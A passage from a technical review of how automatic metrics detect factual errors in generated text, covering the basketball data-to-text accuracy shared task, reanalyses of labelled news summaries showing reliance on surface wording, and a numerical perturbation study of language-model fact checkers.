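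A researcher then combined the three sets of annotations, keeping the errors that at least two annotators had found. Thomson and colleagues later checked this list of 1,836 errors. They accepted the 1,040 that all three annotators had marked identically without checking them again, and showed the other 796 to four people, who unanimously confirmed 702 and confirmed 57 more by three to one. The remaining 37, or 2% of the list, were doubtful. With these removed, the three annotators had individually found 82%, 87% and 82% of the errors, and any two of them together had found at least 95%.

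These recall figures are probably a little high. Three of the four people who checked the list had made the original annotations, and an error that all three had missed could not lower their recall. Thomson and colleagues also tested annotators on 40 human-written summaries in which they had planted 355 errors. At least two annotators found 94% of these, and the annotators also found 63 genuine mistakes by the human writers. The planted errors were swapped names, altered numbers and opposites such as "loss" for "win". The test is good evidence that people notice simple errors, but it did not include a wrong half-time score or a wrong "only other".

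The type an annotator assigns to an error can depend on how far they reason. The instructions told annotators to look back only a few games, so they could mark claims about a longer run as not checkable. But some annotators marked the claim that a team had won four of its last eight games as false, because the team had lost its last five and so could have won at most three of the eight.

### What the three systems got wrong

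All three systems learned from human-written summaries of earlier games. The oldest, by Wiseman and colleagues, could copy values directly from the data. The 2019 system planned the content before writing, and the 2020 system grouped statistics by player and team.

The systems were trained on human-written summaries, but Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that only about 60% of what those summaries contain can be traced to the box score. A system trained on them learns to write about things it has no data for. Human writers often end with the next game, so the systems did too, usually with the wrong opponent and the wrong day. According to Thomson and Reiter, this accounts for many of the 317 name errors in the task's training set, 290 of which involve team names or days of the week.

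Thomson and Reiter divide the number errors into miscopied numbers and miscalculated ones, such as half-time scores. They report that both were common but don't count them separately. The word errors also include terms with and without exact definitions. "Double-double" has one and was wrong 23 times in the 60 texts, while "led" doesn't and was wrong 40 times. Most of the errors with "led" were clear enough that all the annotators agreed on them.

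Of the 51 context errors in the training set, 50 involved a player's name, typically in a place that suggested the wrong team. The 2020 system made the fewest number errors, 5.5 per text against 10.4 for the oldest system, but the most context errors, 1.7 against 0.3. Thomson and Reiter don't know why, though they suggest that the system may have learned to keep statistics with the right player rather than to put players in a sensible order. A developer who looked only at number errors would have seen steady improvement and missed the increase in context errors.

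### The metric already in use

Before the competition, Thomson and Reiter had used the annotations of the first 21 summaries to test the relation generation metric. It found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. 57% of its number flags and about 76% of its name flags were real errors. It cannot report other types of error, and overall it caught about a quarter of the 418 errors the annotators had found.

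Even this result somewhat overstates how well the metric did. Thomson and Reiter adjusted the score by hand to count a match when the metric flagged several numbers where the annotators had marked one wrong name. They also used their extended version of the metric and combined six trained extraction models. They conclude that relation generation could still be useful for names and numbers if it detected them reliably and users understood the limitation.

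### How the four submissions worked

Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, describe the most successful automatic entry, which came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University (Charles-UPF). It works out many derived facts beforehand, so that the final model only has to compare sentences:

1. Handwritten rules turn the game's data into true sentences. They cover 44 kinds of fact from the tables and 85 kinds that follow from them.
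2. A similarity model selects the 40 sentences closest in meaning to the sentence being checked.
3. RoBERTa, a trained language model, reads the selection and the sentence together and labels each word as correct or as one of the error types.

Kasner and colleagues chose the 85 derived facts by reading 20 human-written summaries and noting which derivable facts came up often. These facts include the winning margin, the best and second-best scorers, double-doubles, fourth-quarter comebacks and the half-time score. For the Grizzlies game, the rules would produce something like "The Suns won the first half by 6 points (52-46)". RoBERTa could then find the error in "59-42" by comparing it with that sentence, because the rules have already done the addition.

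This works only for facts that the rules cover and only if the selection includes the right sentence. RoBERTa's limit of 512 word pieces leaves room for only about a tenth of the text generated for a game, according to Kasner and colleagues. If the half-time sentence is not selected, the model has nothing to compare "59-42" with. The data also lacked some facts that human writers mention, such as career highs and players' points by quarter.

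Kasner and colleagues trained the model on the 60 annotated summaries and on human-written summaries in which they had changed names and numbers. In cross-validation on the annotated texts, the version they submitted found 61% of the errors. When they trained the same setup on the artificial errors alone, it found only 17%. Names and numbers account for about two-thirds of the real errors, so the lack of other error types in the artificial data can't explain the whole difference. Artificial errors seem to have been a poor substitute for real ones even when the model had the relevant facts. They do not report results for a version without the 85 derived facts, so it is unclear how much of the entry's success came from precomputing them.

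The EURECOM research institute's entry turns claims into database queries. In *Automatic Verification of Data Summaries*, Rezgui, Saeed and Papotti give an example that credits Bradley Beal with "a game-high 18 points", five rebounds and seven assists. The program finds the three numerical claims by searching for words such as "points" and "assists". Trained classifiers choose a table column and a formula for each claim, and a query fetches the values from Beal's row. The row has 18 points, 5 rebounds and 4 assists, so the program accepts the first two numbers and flags the seven assists. It does not detect "game-high", a separate claim that requires comparing Beal's points with every other player's.

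A query can add, rank and count, so in principle this design could check a half-time score. But the entry's three formulas could only look up a value, test whether it was greater than another, or test whether it was smaller. Rezgui and colleagues report that, in a sentence naming Ben McLemore as the only other Net to reach double figures in points, the program picked out the words "in points" and then discarded them because they included no number. It also skipped sentences that used "he" instead of a name and could not process "double-double" or shooting figures such as "6-for-13".

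Rezgui and colleagues explain that extending the method to check the "strong" first half in the Grizzlies summary would require a query that adds the points from the first two quarters and compares the total with a threshold for "strong". That threshold would apply only to points, so other statistics would need their own. Writing rules for every such word and statistic, or annotating enough examples for a model to learn them, would take a great deal of work.

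According to Thomson and Reiter, the entry from the National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL) used separate rules for the opening, middle and end of a summary to find wrong names and words. It also used a classifier to predict which statistic each number referred to, and another tool to identify whom words like "he" referred to. It was the only entry that also used the human-written summary of the same game.

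Université Laval's entry used a program to mark possible errors and a person to check them. As Garneau and Lamontagne (2021) describe in *Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy*, the program uses simple rules for numbers and names. It marks a number as wrong if it can't match the number and a name in the sentence to a row and column of the box score, and it marks a name as wrong if the name doesn't appear anywhere in the box score. For other error types, it uses classifiers whose input is the words of the sentence, without any game data. They can learn that a particular word is often wrong, but they can't determine whether it is wrong in a given game.

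One person then reviewed each summary using the program's marks, the surrounding sentences, and links to the box score and other data. This took 10 to 15 minutes per game, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for each of the three annotators in the full protocol. The organisers scored the program's marks alone as well as the final human version, so Laval has two sets of results.

### Results by type of error

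Reiter and Thomson (2020) set out in advance, in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, how they would match an entry's flags with the list. A flag counts towards the overall score if it overlaps with a listed error, even if it has the wrong type. It counts towards the score for a type only if the type is also right. Each cell in the table below gives recall, then precision, in per cent.

| Type | Charles-UPF | NIJL | Laval, program only | Eurecom | Laval, with human |
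|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 78 / 75 | 70 / 42 | 44 / 35 | 21 / 33 | 86 / 88 |
| Name | 75 / 85 | 36 / 97 | 59 / 79 | 0 / – | 92 / 94 |
| Word | 51 / 48 | 35 / 30 | 36 / 14 | 1 / 10 | 68 / 73 |
| Context | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 75 / 40 |
| Not checkable | 0 / – | 0 / – | 50 / 19 | 0 / – | 24 / 39 |
| All | 69 / 76 | 52 / 49 | 50 / 33 | 8 / 31 | 84 / 88 |

Charles-UPF was clearly the best automatic entry. It found about three-quarters of the number and name errors, half of the word errors and no context errors. Kasner and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Names and numbers often appear word for word in the input or in the generated facts, so they are easier to check, and errors in them were also the most common in the training data. These results don't show how much each explanation contributes, because the rarer error types also needed more inference.

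The number row combines miscopied and miscalculated numbers. Charles-UPF found 174 of the row's 224 errors. If, for example, 56 of those errors needed a calculation, the entry could have found 78% of each kind, or all 168 copying errors and just 6 of the other 56. Its precomputed half-time scores make the second possibility unlikely, but the published figure of 78% still does not show how well any entry detected miscalculated numbers.

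Some of the success with names probably involved no checking either. The box score doesn't include the next opponent, so Laval's second rule would mark that name as wrong even if the system had guessed correctly. The rule's precision of 79% reflects how rarely the systems guessed right. A model trained on the annotated summaries, like Charles-UPF's, could also learn that sentences about the next game are usually wrong. Both would flag many more correct names if the system writing the summaries had the fixture list.

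The zeros for context errors are based on only eight cases. A metric that detects a quarter of such errors on average would miss all eight about one time in ten. The zeros also show only that no entry correctly labelled a context error. Charles-UPF located about 25 errors but gave them the wrong type, and some of those may have been context errors that it labelled as name errors. The design of the entries is a stronger reason than the zeros to expect them to miss context errors. Charles-UPF checks each sentence without its neighbours, so it can't take into account that a sentence about Isaiah Thomas follows one about the Grizzlies, and Eurecom's queries test only what a claim states.

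The human annotator at Laval found six of the eight context errors with 15 flags, which gives the recall of 75% and the precision of 40%. These counts are also a weak basis for an estimate. The same procedure had a recall of 16% and a precision of 8% on the 60 training texts, which have 51 context errors. Garneau and Lamontagne attribute the improvement to experience, since the annotator did the training texts first and began with little knowledge of basketball. The annotator needed several summaries, for example, to learn that "led the bench" refers only to players who did not start the game. Luck may have contributed too, because the test set contains so few context errors.

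It is unclear how much the program's marks helped. Garneau and Lamontagne report that the marks often fell on the wrong words but still drew attention to sentences that contained an error, especially a context error. They had no comparison group working without the marks. The final recall of 84% is about the same as the 82% to 87% that the original annotators each achieved without marks. The marks may have saved time without improving accuracy, but the comparison is rough because the original annotators knew the sport better and helped create the list. Of the 38 claims that were not checkable, the human correctly identified 9 and the program 19, although the program needed about 100 flags to do so.

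### The 84 errors that every metric missed

Thomson and Reiter then examined the 84 test errors that none of the automatic entries had found. They grouped them by the kind of sentence in which they appeared:

| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 27 | Buddy Hield gets the 29 points that Eric Gordon scored |
| Comparison of two teams | 26 | The Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" in the first quarter |
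| "Only other" | 14 | Ben McLemore was the "only other" Net in double figures |
| Data from other games | 11 | An average over previous games, or the next fixture |
| Group of players | 6 | A wrongly described duo |

More than two-thirds of these errors, 57 of the 84, were in sentences that need a comparison, a check of several players or data from another game. This fits the view that such claims are harder for metrics but doesn't prove it, because Thomson and Reiter did not sort the other 538 errors in the same way. If two-thirds of all the errors in the test set were in such sentences, metrics would have missed those errors about as often as the rest.

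Their figures for error types allow a fairer comparison. Word, context and not-checkable errors make up 45% of the 84 errors that every metric missed, but only 30% of the full list. About 38 of the 186 errors of these types (20%) were therefore missed by every metric, compared with about 46 of the 436 name and number errors (11%). So the types that usually need more interpretation were about twice as likely to be missed by all the metrics. Type is only a rough guide to difficulty, however, since a wrong half-time score counts as a number error and a simple "won" for "lost" counts as a word error.

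The scoring may explain some of the 27 simple errors, which complexity does not explain. In the Hield example, the player's name is wrong, and the sentence also lists points, assists, rebounds and steals. The annotators' rule favours one correction to the name over several corrections to the numbers. A metric might instead flag the numbers because they don't match Hield's. Under the published matching rules, none of those flags would overlap with the name, so the metric would be given several false alarms and a missed error even though it had detected a real mismatch. Thomson and Reiter had adjusted for such cases when they tested relation generation, but they mention no adjustment in the shared task and don't report how often the problem arose.

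The Hield sentence is also less simple than its category suggests, because it contains two derived claims as well as the lookup error. Checking that he "led the second unit" requires ranking the substitutes, and checking that his total was a "season-high" requires searching earlier games. A metric could be right about the lookup error and wrong about the derived claims.

At least one metric flagged nearly every wrong number. Cardinal numbers make up about a third of the full list of errors but only 8% of the 84 that every metric missed, so only about 7 of the 205 number errors went undetected. This is surprising if metrics can't calculate, because miscalculated numbers were common. Charles-UPF's precomputed facts may explain part of the result. But Laval's program also flags numbers that it can't find in the box score, including half-time scores, whether they are right or wrong. Only 35%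 of its number flags, and 42% of NIJL's, matched a listed number error. When several metrics of this kind run on the same text, few wrong numbers will go unflagged, even if none of the metrics can calculate the right ones.

A lookup would miss the error in the first-quarter sentence about the Nets. The score was 28-28, so both numbers are in the data, but "out-scoring" is wrong because the teams were tied. Thomson and Reiter note that many of the errors in comparisons also had wrong numbers nearby. A metric that flagged those numbers would have found part of the problem but still missed the incorrect comparison.

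The figure of 14 "only other" errors also needs some caution because it counts individual errors, not sentences. The sentence about "Dwyane Dragic" alone contained seven, so the 14 could come from a handful of sentences. The explanation for missing them does not depend on the count, however. Checking an "only other" claim requires the rest of the text, which Charles-UPF did not look at, and Eurecom discarded the phrase.

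The 84 errors are 14% of the test list, and Thomson and Reiter expected this share to rise as systems stopped making simple mistakes. If a better system made only a fifth of the 538 errors that at least one metric caught, but still made all 84 of the others, it would make 192 errors instead of 622, and 44% of them would be errors that no metric detects. A better system would probably make fewer complex errors too, so the real share depends on how quickly each kind declines.

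### Newer systems and other subjects

The three systems date from 2017 to 2020, and large language models have since replaced designs like theirs. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) found 3,312 errors in 180 summaries by two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, or about 18 per summary. That is close to the average for the older systems, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the newer models worked from play-by-play records, which list the events of a game in order, and the annotators judged their summaries against that input rather than against the real world. The format of the input also strongly affected the number of errors.

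Sundararajan and colleagues also revised the error types. They split word errors into objective and subjective ones, which separates a wrong "double-double" from a doubtful "strong". They kept a single type for numbers, so a miscopied total and a miscalculated one still have the same label. A label for derived numbers would make it possible to measure how much recall falls when a number needs a calculation, which was not possible in the shared task.

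The competition covered only basketball, but errors of the same kinds occur elsewhere. Thomson and colleagues applied their annotation method to a few texts on other subjects. A baseball summary stated that a player had hit his second home run in "two days", although it was the first game of the season. The annotators marked "two" as a context error because it implies that the season was already under way. Another system, describing a table of tank production, wrote that output rose from 93 in November to 96 in December. The correct figure for December was 44, so fixing the sentence requires changing the rise to a fall as well as changing the number. Thomson and colleagues used these texts to test the annotation method rather than any metric, so there are no recall figures to compare with those from basketball.

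## Reanalysis of labelled summaries: do metrics follow surface resemblance?

The basketball test set has 622 errors, all from one sport. Much more material is available in summaries of news articles, meetings and other documents, thousands of which annotators have already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their source. Several researchers have run metrics on these summaries again and sorted the results in new ways to find out whether the scores depend on the facts or mainly on how closely a summary's wording resembles its source. If they depend mainly on wording, metrics may mark correct derived facts as errors.

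### Errors within and between statements

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, built an early collection of summaries that records the type of each error. Three annotators judged every sentence of 2,250 machine-written news summaries, choosing from seven error types in three groups. The examples below refer to a short text about vaccines. In it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after scientists had sequenced the virus's DNA and then shown successful trials.

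| Group | Error types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a statement | Wrong relation, wrong entity, wrong circumstance (such as a date) | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Between statements | Wrong or unclear reference (such as "they"), wrong link (such as order or cause) | Scientists have to show successful trials, then sequence the DNA |
| Not verifiable | Information absent from the article, meaningless grammar | China has already started COVID-19 vaccine trials |

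Both events in the second example are in the text, but in the opposite order. A checker that looks for each event separately will find both and miss the error.

Pagnoni and colleagues measured agreement between the metrics and the annotators as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They adjusted for differences between summarisation systems and between datasets, which can make a metric look better than it is. A version of BERTScore that compared the summary with the article scored highest, at 0.27. FactCC reached 0.20, one version of ROUGE 0.14, and the question-answering metric QAGS 0.06.

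They then left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlation. A large drop means the metric had been responding to the errors in that group. FactCC was the best metric for errors within a statement, but it was nearly uncorrelated with errors between statements. Both question-answering metrics were negatively correlated with them. The best metric for errors between statements was DAE, an entailment model that checks each grammatical connection between words separately.

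FactCC's result fits its training on swapped words. But each group in the comparison mixes several types of error. Wrong names are grouped with wrong relations and dates, and wrong links with wrong pronouns, so the results don't show how well any metric detects wrong links alone. FRANK also has no separate type for numbers that need calculation.

On the longer news summaries, the two newest systems, BERTSum and BART, made fewer errors overall, mainly because they made fewer errors within statements. Errors between statements therefore made up a larger share of the total. Thomson and Reiter expected the same of complex errors in basketball summaries.

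### Summaries that surface features misjudge

Ramprasad and Wallace tested reliance on wording more directly. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone:

- the share of word pairs that the summary and source have in common
- the share of the summary's names that are in the source
- the average similarity between each summary sentence and its closest source sentence
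- the shares of words and sentences in the summary that are new
- the length of the source relative to the summary

The network never compares the facts. If it gives a summary a probability $p$ of being faithful, its confidence is $|p - 0.5|$. Ramprasad and Wallace used its answers and confidence to sort summaries into three groups:

| Network's answer | Confidence in the top 80% | Confidence in the bottom 20% |
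|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the human label | Easy | Medium |
| Disagrees with the human label | Hard | Medium |

They ran six metrics on each group and measured the chance that a faithful summary would score higher than an unfaithful one. All six did best on the easy group and poorly on the hard one. QuestEval, which uses question answering, and the trained version of SummaC did much worse on the medium group than on the easy one. Three newer trained models (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, did better on the medium group.

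Hard summaries are unfaithful ones that look faithful, or faithful ones that look unfaithful. A metric that gives any weight to wording will do worse on them, because their wording is misleading. The drop is good evidence that metrics use cues related to wording, but it doesn't show how much of their success on ordinary summaries depends on those cues. The network also learned mostly from older news summaries, while the test texts included dialogues, Reddit posts and clinical notes. Some summaries may have been hard only because the network had not seen that kind of text.

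Wrong human labels would exaggerate the drop too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries are mislabelled, and that the network judges 75% of summaries correctly whether or not their labels are right. It will disagree with the label on 225 of the 900 correctly labelled summaries and on 75 of the 100 mislabelled ones. The label is therefore wrong in 75 of the 300 disagreements, but in only 25 of the 700 agreements. A perfect metric would appear to be 75% accurate where the network disagrees with the label and 96% accurate where it agrees.

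Labelling mistakes do seem to be common. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge each sentence of summaries that people had labelled only as a whole. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, so the human labels should match the lowest sentence judgment. But on two of the four collections, they matched the average judgment better for all five models, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. Annotators seem to have accepted some summaries that were only mostly right. Between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection, contained a sentence that all five models flagged. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found 61 unfaithful. The same pattern appeared within single sentences, so labelling sentence by sentence doesn't completely solve the problem.

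### Corrections, harmless edits and empty phrases

Edited summaries give evidence that depends less on the labels. Ramprasad and Wallace used pairs made up of a faulty summary and a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a language model make harmless edits, such as paraphrasing or simplifying the text. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score, and its scores should hardly change after the harmless edits.

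QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully when errors were corrected. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to the faulty summary strongly affected all the metrics except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini. Scores often rose at least as much as they did for a real correction, although the original error was still there. One reason is that sentence scores are averaged. If a metric gives two sentences 0.2 and 0.6, the summary scores 0.4, and adding a copied sentence that scores 0.98 raises the average to 0.59.

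MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when an edit added a negation without changing the meaning. In one case, the edit changed an author who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day to one who "did not realize" that it was not on that day.

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for phrases that were especially common in high-scoring summaries. One was "the document discusses", which has no factual content. On average, four metrics (SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) scored such phrases alone more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15. In an example chosen for its large effect, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the phrase was added after it.

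GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable metric in these tests, but it had a different weakness when the source contradicted well-known facts. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of these cases, whereas it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases with ordinary sources. A model that has memorized a game's half-time score could similarly rate it as correct without adding the quarters.

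### Paraphrase and distance

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, examined five metrics on 11 datasets of claims paired with documents. They split one dataset into its four parts, giving 14 sets in total. The metrics were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models, the largest of which is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

Two metrics with similar overall scores often flagged different claims. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but Godbole and Jia found that on 5 of the 14 sets, both metrics flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 53% and caught 67%.

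Godbole and Jia then sorted the claims by the share of their word pairs that also occur in the document. All five metrics tended to accept unsupported claims with high overlap and reject supported ones with low overlap. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. The metrics can therefore easily miss a small error in a mostly copied sentence, and are likely to wrongly flag a correct sentence that is heavily paraphrased.

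The other bias they found concerns evidence from distant parts of a document. Metrics that can read only short texts split the document $d$ into chunks $d^{(1)}, \dots, d^{(K)}$ and accept a claim $c$ if any single chunk supports it:

$$A(d,c) = \max_{k} A(d^{(k)}, c)$$

Splitting a document into chunks has the same limitation as SummaC's choice of the best sentence, but with longer passages. To measure the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran the same model, Bespoke-MiniCheck, on documents of more than 500 words, once with the whole document and once with chunks. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, chunking reduced the share of supported claims that the model accepted from 84.4% to 63.3%, and increased the share of unsupported claims that it caught only from 86.5% to 90.6%.

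They also identified claims whose wording comes from more than one chunk. For each claim, they calculated

$$\text{R2-diff} = \text{overlap}(d,c) - \max_k \text{overlap}(d^{(k)},c)$$

where overlap is the share of the claim's word pairs found in the text. A positive value means that no single chunk contains all the matching pairs. For these claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 sets. The opposite change always stayed below 5%.

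One of the 14 sets contains texts written from structured data, as basketball summaries are. On this set, GPT-4-turbo rejected 7% of the supported claims, Bespoke-MiniCheck 19%, and the two smaller MiniCheck models 36% and 51%. This may be partly because a sentence resembles a data record less than it resembles an article. Godbole and Jia did not separate copied facts from derived ones, so it is unknown how much calculation contributed to these errors.

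### Would these biases penalise a correct inference?

A correct half-time score introduces a new number, which lowers overlap with the source, and the quarter scores needed to calculate it may be in different chunks. But a claim can have low overlap without needing inference, or need inference and still have fairly high overlap.

The quarter scores from the earlier example show the difference. The Grizzlies scored 25 and 21 in the first two quarters, and the Suns scored 29 and 23. Suppose the source gives each score in a sentence like "The Suns scored 29 points in the first quarter".

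| Claim | True? | Word pairs in the source | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Grizzlies scored 21 points in the first quarter | No | 8 of 8 | Lookup |
| Memphis put up 25 in the opening period | Yes | 1 of 7 | Lookup, after recognising the paraphrase |
| The Grizzlies scored more points in the first quarter than in the second quarter | Yes | 9 of 13 | Comparison |
| The Suns scored 52 points in the first half | Yes | 5 of 8 | Addition |
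| The Suns scored 42 points in the first half | No | 5 of 8 | Addition |

A metric that relies on overlap would get the first two claims wrong, although neither needs a calculation, and would give the two half-time claims the same verdict. Ramprasad and Wallace's hard group can therefore contain many simple lookups, and their easy group can contain derived facts that happen to have the expected wording, so a drop in performance on hard summaries doesn't measure how well metrics calculate.

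R2-diff has a similar limitation. If the first and second quarters are in separate chunks, R2-diff is positive for the comparison in the third row, because "second quarter" is in only one of them. It is zero for the claim that the Suns scored 52, because all five of the claim's matching word pairs, such as "Suns scored" and "points in", are in the sentence about the first quarter. R2-diff detects claims whose wording comes from several chunks, so it can miss a claim that adds numbers from different chunks.

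A better test would compare claims that overlap equally with the source but need different operations to check. Annotators would first have to record which operation each claim needs, such as a lookup, a sum or a comparison. Ding and colleagues' label for implicitly supported sentences captures some of this, but it doesn't separate arithmetic from other inferences.

### Correct deductions that models flag

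False alarms give more direct evidence. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to list every inconsistency between a news text and its summary. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of its reports were right. The other 34% were false alarms.

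The researchers then read 100 false alarms from each model and sorted them into five categories. One of the two most common was "missed deduction", in which the model penalised a correct inference by flagging a fact that follows directly from the text. The other was "omission", in which the model flagged something the summary left out, although the prompt covered only what the summary stated.

Their example of a missed deduction involves no arithmetic. The text mentions a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid and then calls it the Hayabusa2 probe. The model's objection was that the text never states that Hayabusa2 is Japanese. A reader infers this by recognising that both sentences describe the same object. The category covers deductions of any kind, so a high share of missed deductions doesn't necessarily mean that the models often reject correct sums.

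The errors that the models missed, by contrast, were most often details that were true but absent from the text, such as the name of the asteroid, Ryugu. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the replacements. In this test, the model accepted too many additions because it knew they were true, and it rejected too many deductions because it failed to make the necessary connections.

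Human annotators can reject correct deductions too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built their collection by correcting older annotations. According to one source text, 89 of 157 school closures between the academic years 2006-07 and 2015-16 were in mainly rural areas. The summary put the share at "almost half" and the period at "the past decade". The share is 57%, so "almost half" is wrong, but the original annotator also marked "the past decade" as an error, although the text supports it. A metric that correctly accepted the phrase would not have matched that annotation. The original annotations also missed many errors, including some in 128 of the 500 summaries marked as consistent.

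### Long documents and newer metrics

In a long document, the evidence for a claim can be spread over many pages. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran six metrics on summaries of science fiction stories and legal judgments, and on answers based on several computer science papers. They checked each sentence by retrieving the most similar source sentences, scoring the sentence against each one and keeping the highest score. They also tried adding one or two neighbouring sentences on each side of the retrieved ones.

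More context usually raised the scores, but by very different amounts. With two neighbours on each side, AlignScore's average for the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60, while the simple version of SummaC rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. This fits SummaC's design, which compares single sentences. Nearby text can supply a missing step in a legal argument, but not the other half of a calculation that is in another chapter.

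Mujahid and colleagues also measured each claim's average similarity to all the sentences in the source, treating a high value as a sign of a broad claim with scattered evidence. Metric scores fell as claims became broader in the legal summaries and, less clearly, in the fiction. For the computer science papers, scores from several metrics rose, perhaps because different papers repeated the same point. UniEval and MiniCheck were steadier than the other metrics on the law and fiction, although their scores also fell somewhat for the broadest claims.

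These results fit the idea that scattered evidence is harder to use, but the study did not compare the scores with human judgments of the claims. If broad claims are more often wrong, a good metric should score them lower. A claim can also be similar to many sentences without needing evidence from several of them. For example, the claim that a story takes place on a spaceship may resemble most of the story, but one sentence can be enough to support it.

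Developers sometimes exclude inference deliberately. *LongSumEval* (2026), a question-answering metric for long documents, checks what a summary covers by having a model use it to answer questions based on the source. The prompt for this step tells the model to use only explicit information and not to infer anything. If a summary gives the half-time score but doesn't name the leader, the metric could mark "Who led at half-time?" as unanswerable. A more capable model would follow that instruction more closely, so using one might not improve the result.

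Newer metrics have partly closed the gap. A model that can read a whole document avoids the losses that Godbole and Jia traced to chunking, and the newer metrics in Ramprasad and Wallace's study did better when surface features were only a weak guide. The evidence on deduction is less encouraging, but the four models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so current models may well make fewer of these mistakes. Even a model that can calculate may still miss errors if the prompt or the metric's design doesn't let it use that ability.

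## Controlled alteration: changing one number and watching the verdict

Summaries that a metric gets wrong usually differ from those it gets right in several ways, such as topic, length and the kind of fact they state, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. A perturbation test avoids this problem by changing one feature of a claim, leaving the source as it is, and checking whether the metric's verdict changes as it should.

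In the invented table of quarter scores, "The Suns scored 29 points in the first quarter" is true. Changing 29 to 39 makes the sentence false but leaves the evidence and every other word the same. A metric that accepts both versions is not using the number. Collections of annotated errors rarely allow this comparison, because few pair each faulty sentence with a correct version.

The test also needs alterations that should not change the verdict, such as writing "twenty-nine" for 29. A metric that rejected every altered sentence would catch all the false ones but wrongly reject these too.

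Most studies report the two halves of a pair separately. Suppose a metric accepts a share $a$ of the true originals and rejects a share $r$ of their falsified versions. The share $p$ of pairs in which it is right about both lies in the range

$$\max(0,\ a + r - 1) \ \le\ p\ \le\ \min(a, r)$$

With 80% on each half, a metric could be right about both versions in as few as 60% of the pairs.

A perturbation test covers only the errors its designer thought of, and these may differ from real errors. For example, the artificial errors used to train Kasner and colleagues' basketball checker differed from real ones.

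### Six alterations of real claims

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims about numbers that fact-checking organisations have investigated. Each claim comes with a text as evidence. They left out claims labelled "conflicting" and removed summaries from the evidence because the summaries could have given away the verdict. This left 260 true claims and 604 false ones. A program found and altered the numbers, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

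| Alteration | Claim stays true | Claim becomes false | Claims made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | "12" becomes "twelve" | "12" becomes "fifteen" | 213 |
| Rounding | "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars" | It becomes "about 1200 dollars" | 170 |
| Range | "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent" | It becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" | 188 |
| Random replacement | – | "100,000" becomes "423,823" | 213 |
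| Masking | – | "100,000" becomes "######" | 213 |
| Negative number | – | "4%" becomes "-4%" | 51 |

They also altered the claims that were already false, which stayed false. The larger models usually rejected more than 90% of these, so the claims that started out true are more informative.

Each model received the claim and the evidence and had to answer true or false. The table below shows the percentage of unaltered true claims each model accepted, followed by the percentage of falsified claims it rejected. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

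| Model | Unaltered, accepted | Words | Rounding | Range | Random | Negative | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 69 | 88 | 82 | 91 | 63 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84 | 59 | 78 | 80 | 85 | 43 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 86 | 78 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 73 | 89 | 91 | 91 | 47 | 19 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 76 | 86 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 33 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 84 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 55 | 26 |
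| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 72 | 83 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 59 | 17 |

Most models rejected most random replacements, wrong ranges and wrong rounded figures. All the models did badly on masked numbers, and most did badly on negative ones. Reasoning helped Qwen3-32B considerably with numbers written in words but didn't help Gemini with them, and it helped neither model with masked numbers.

These percentages overstate how often a verdict changed for the right reason. GPT-5 rejected 89% of the random replacements, but it also rejected 24% of the unaltered true claims. If the altered claims are typical of the rest, it judged both versions correctly in between 65% and 76% of the pairs.

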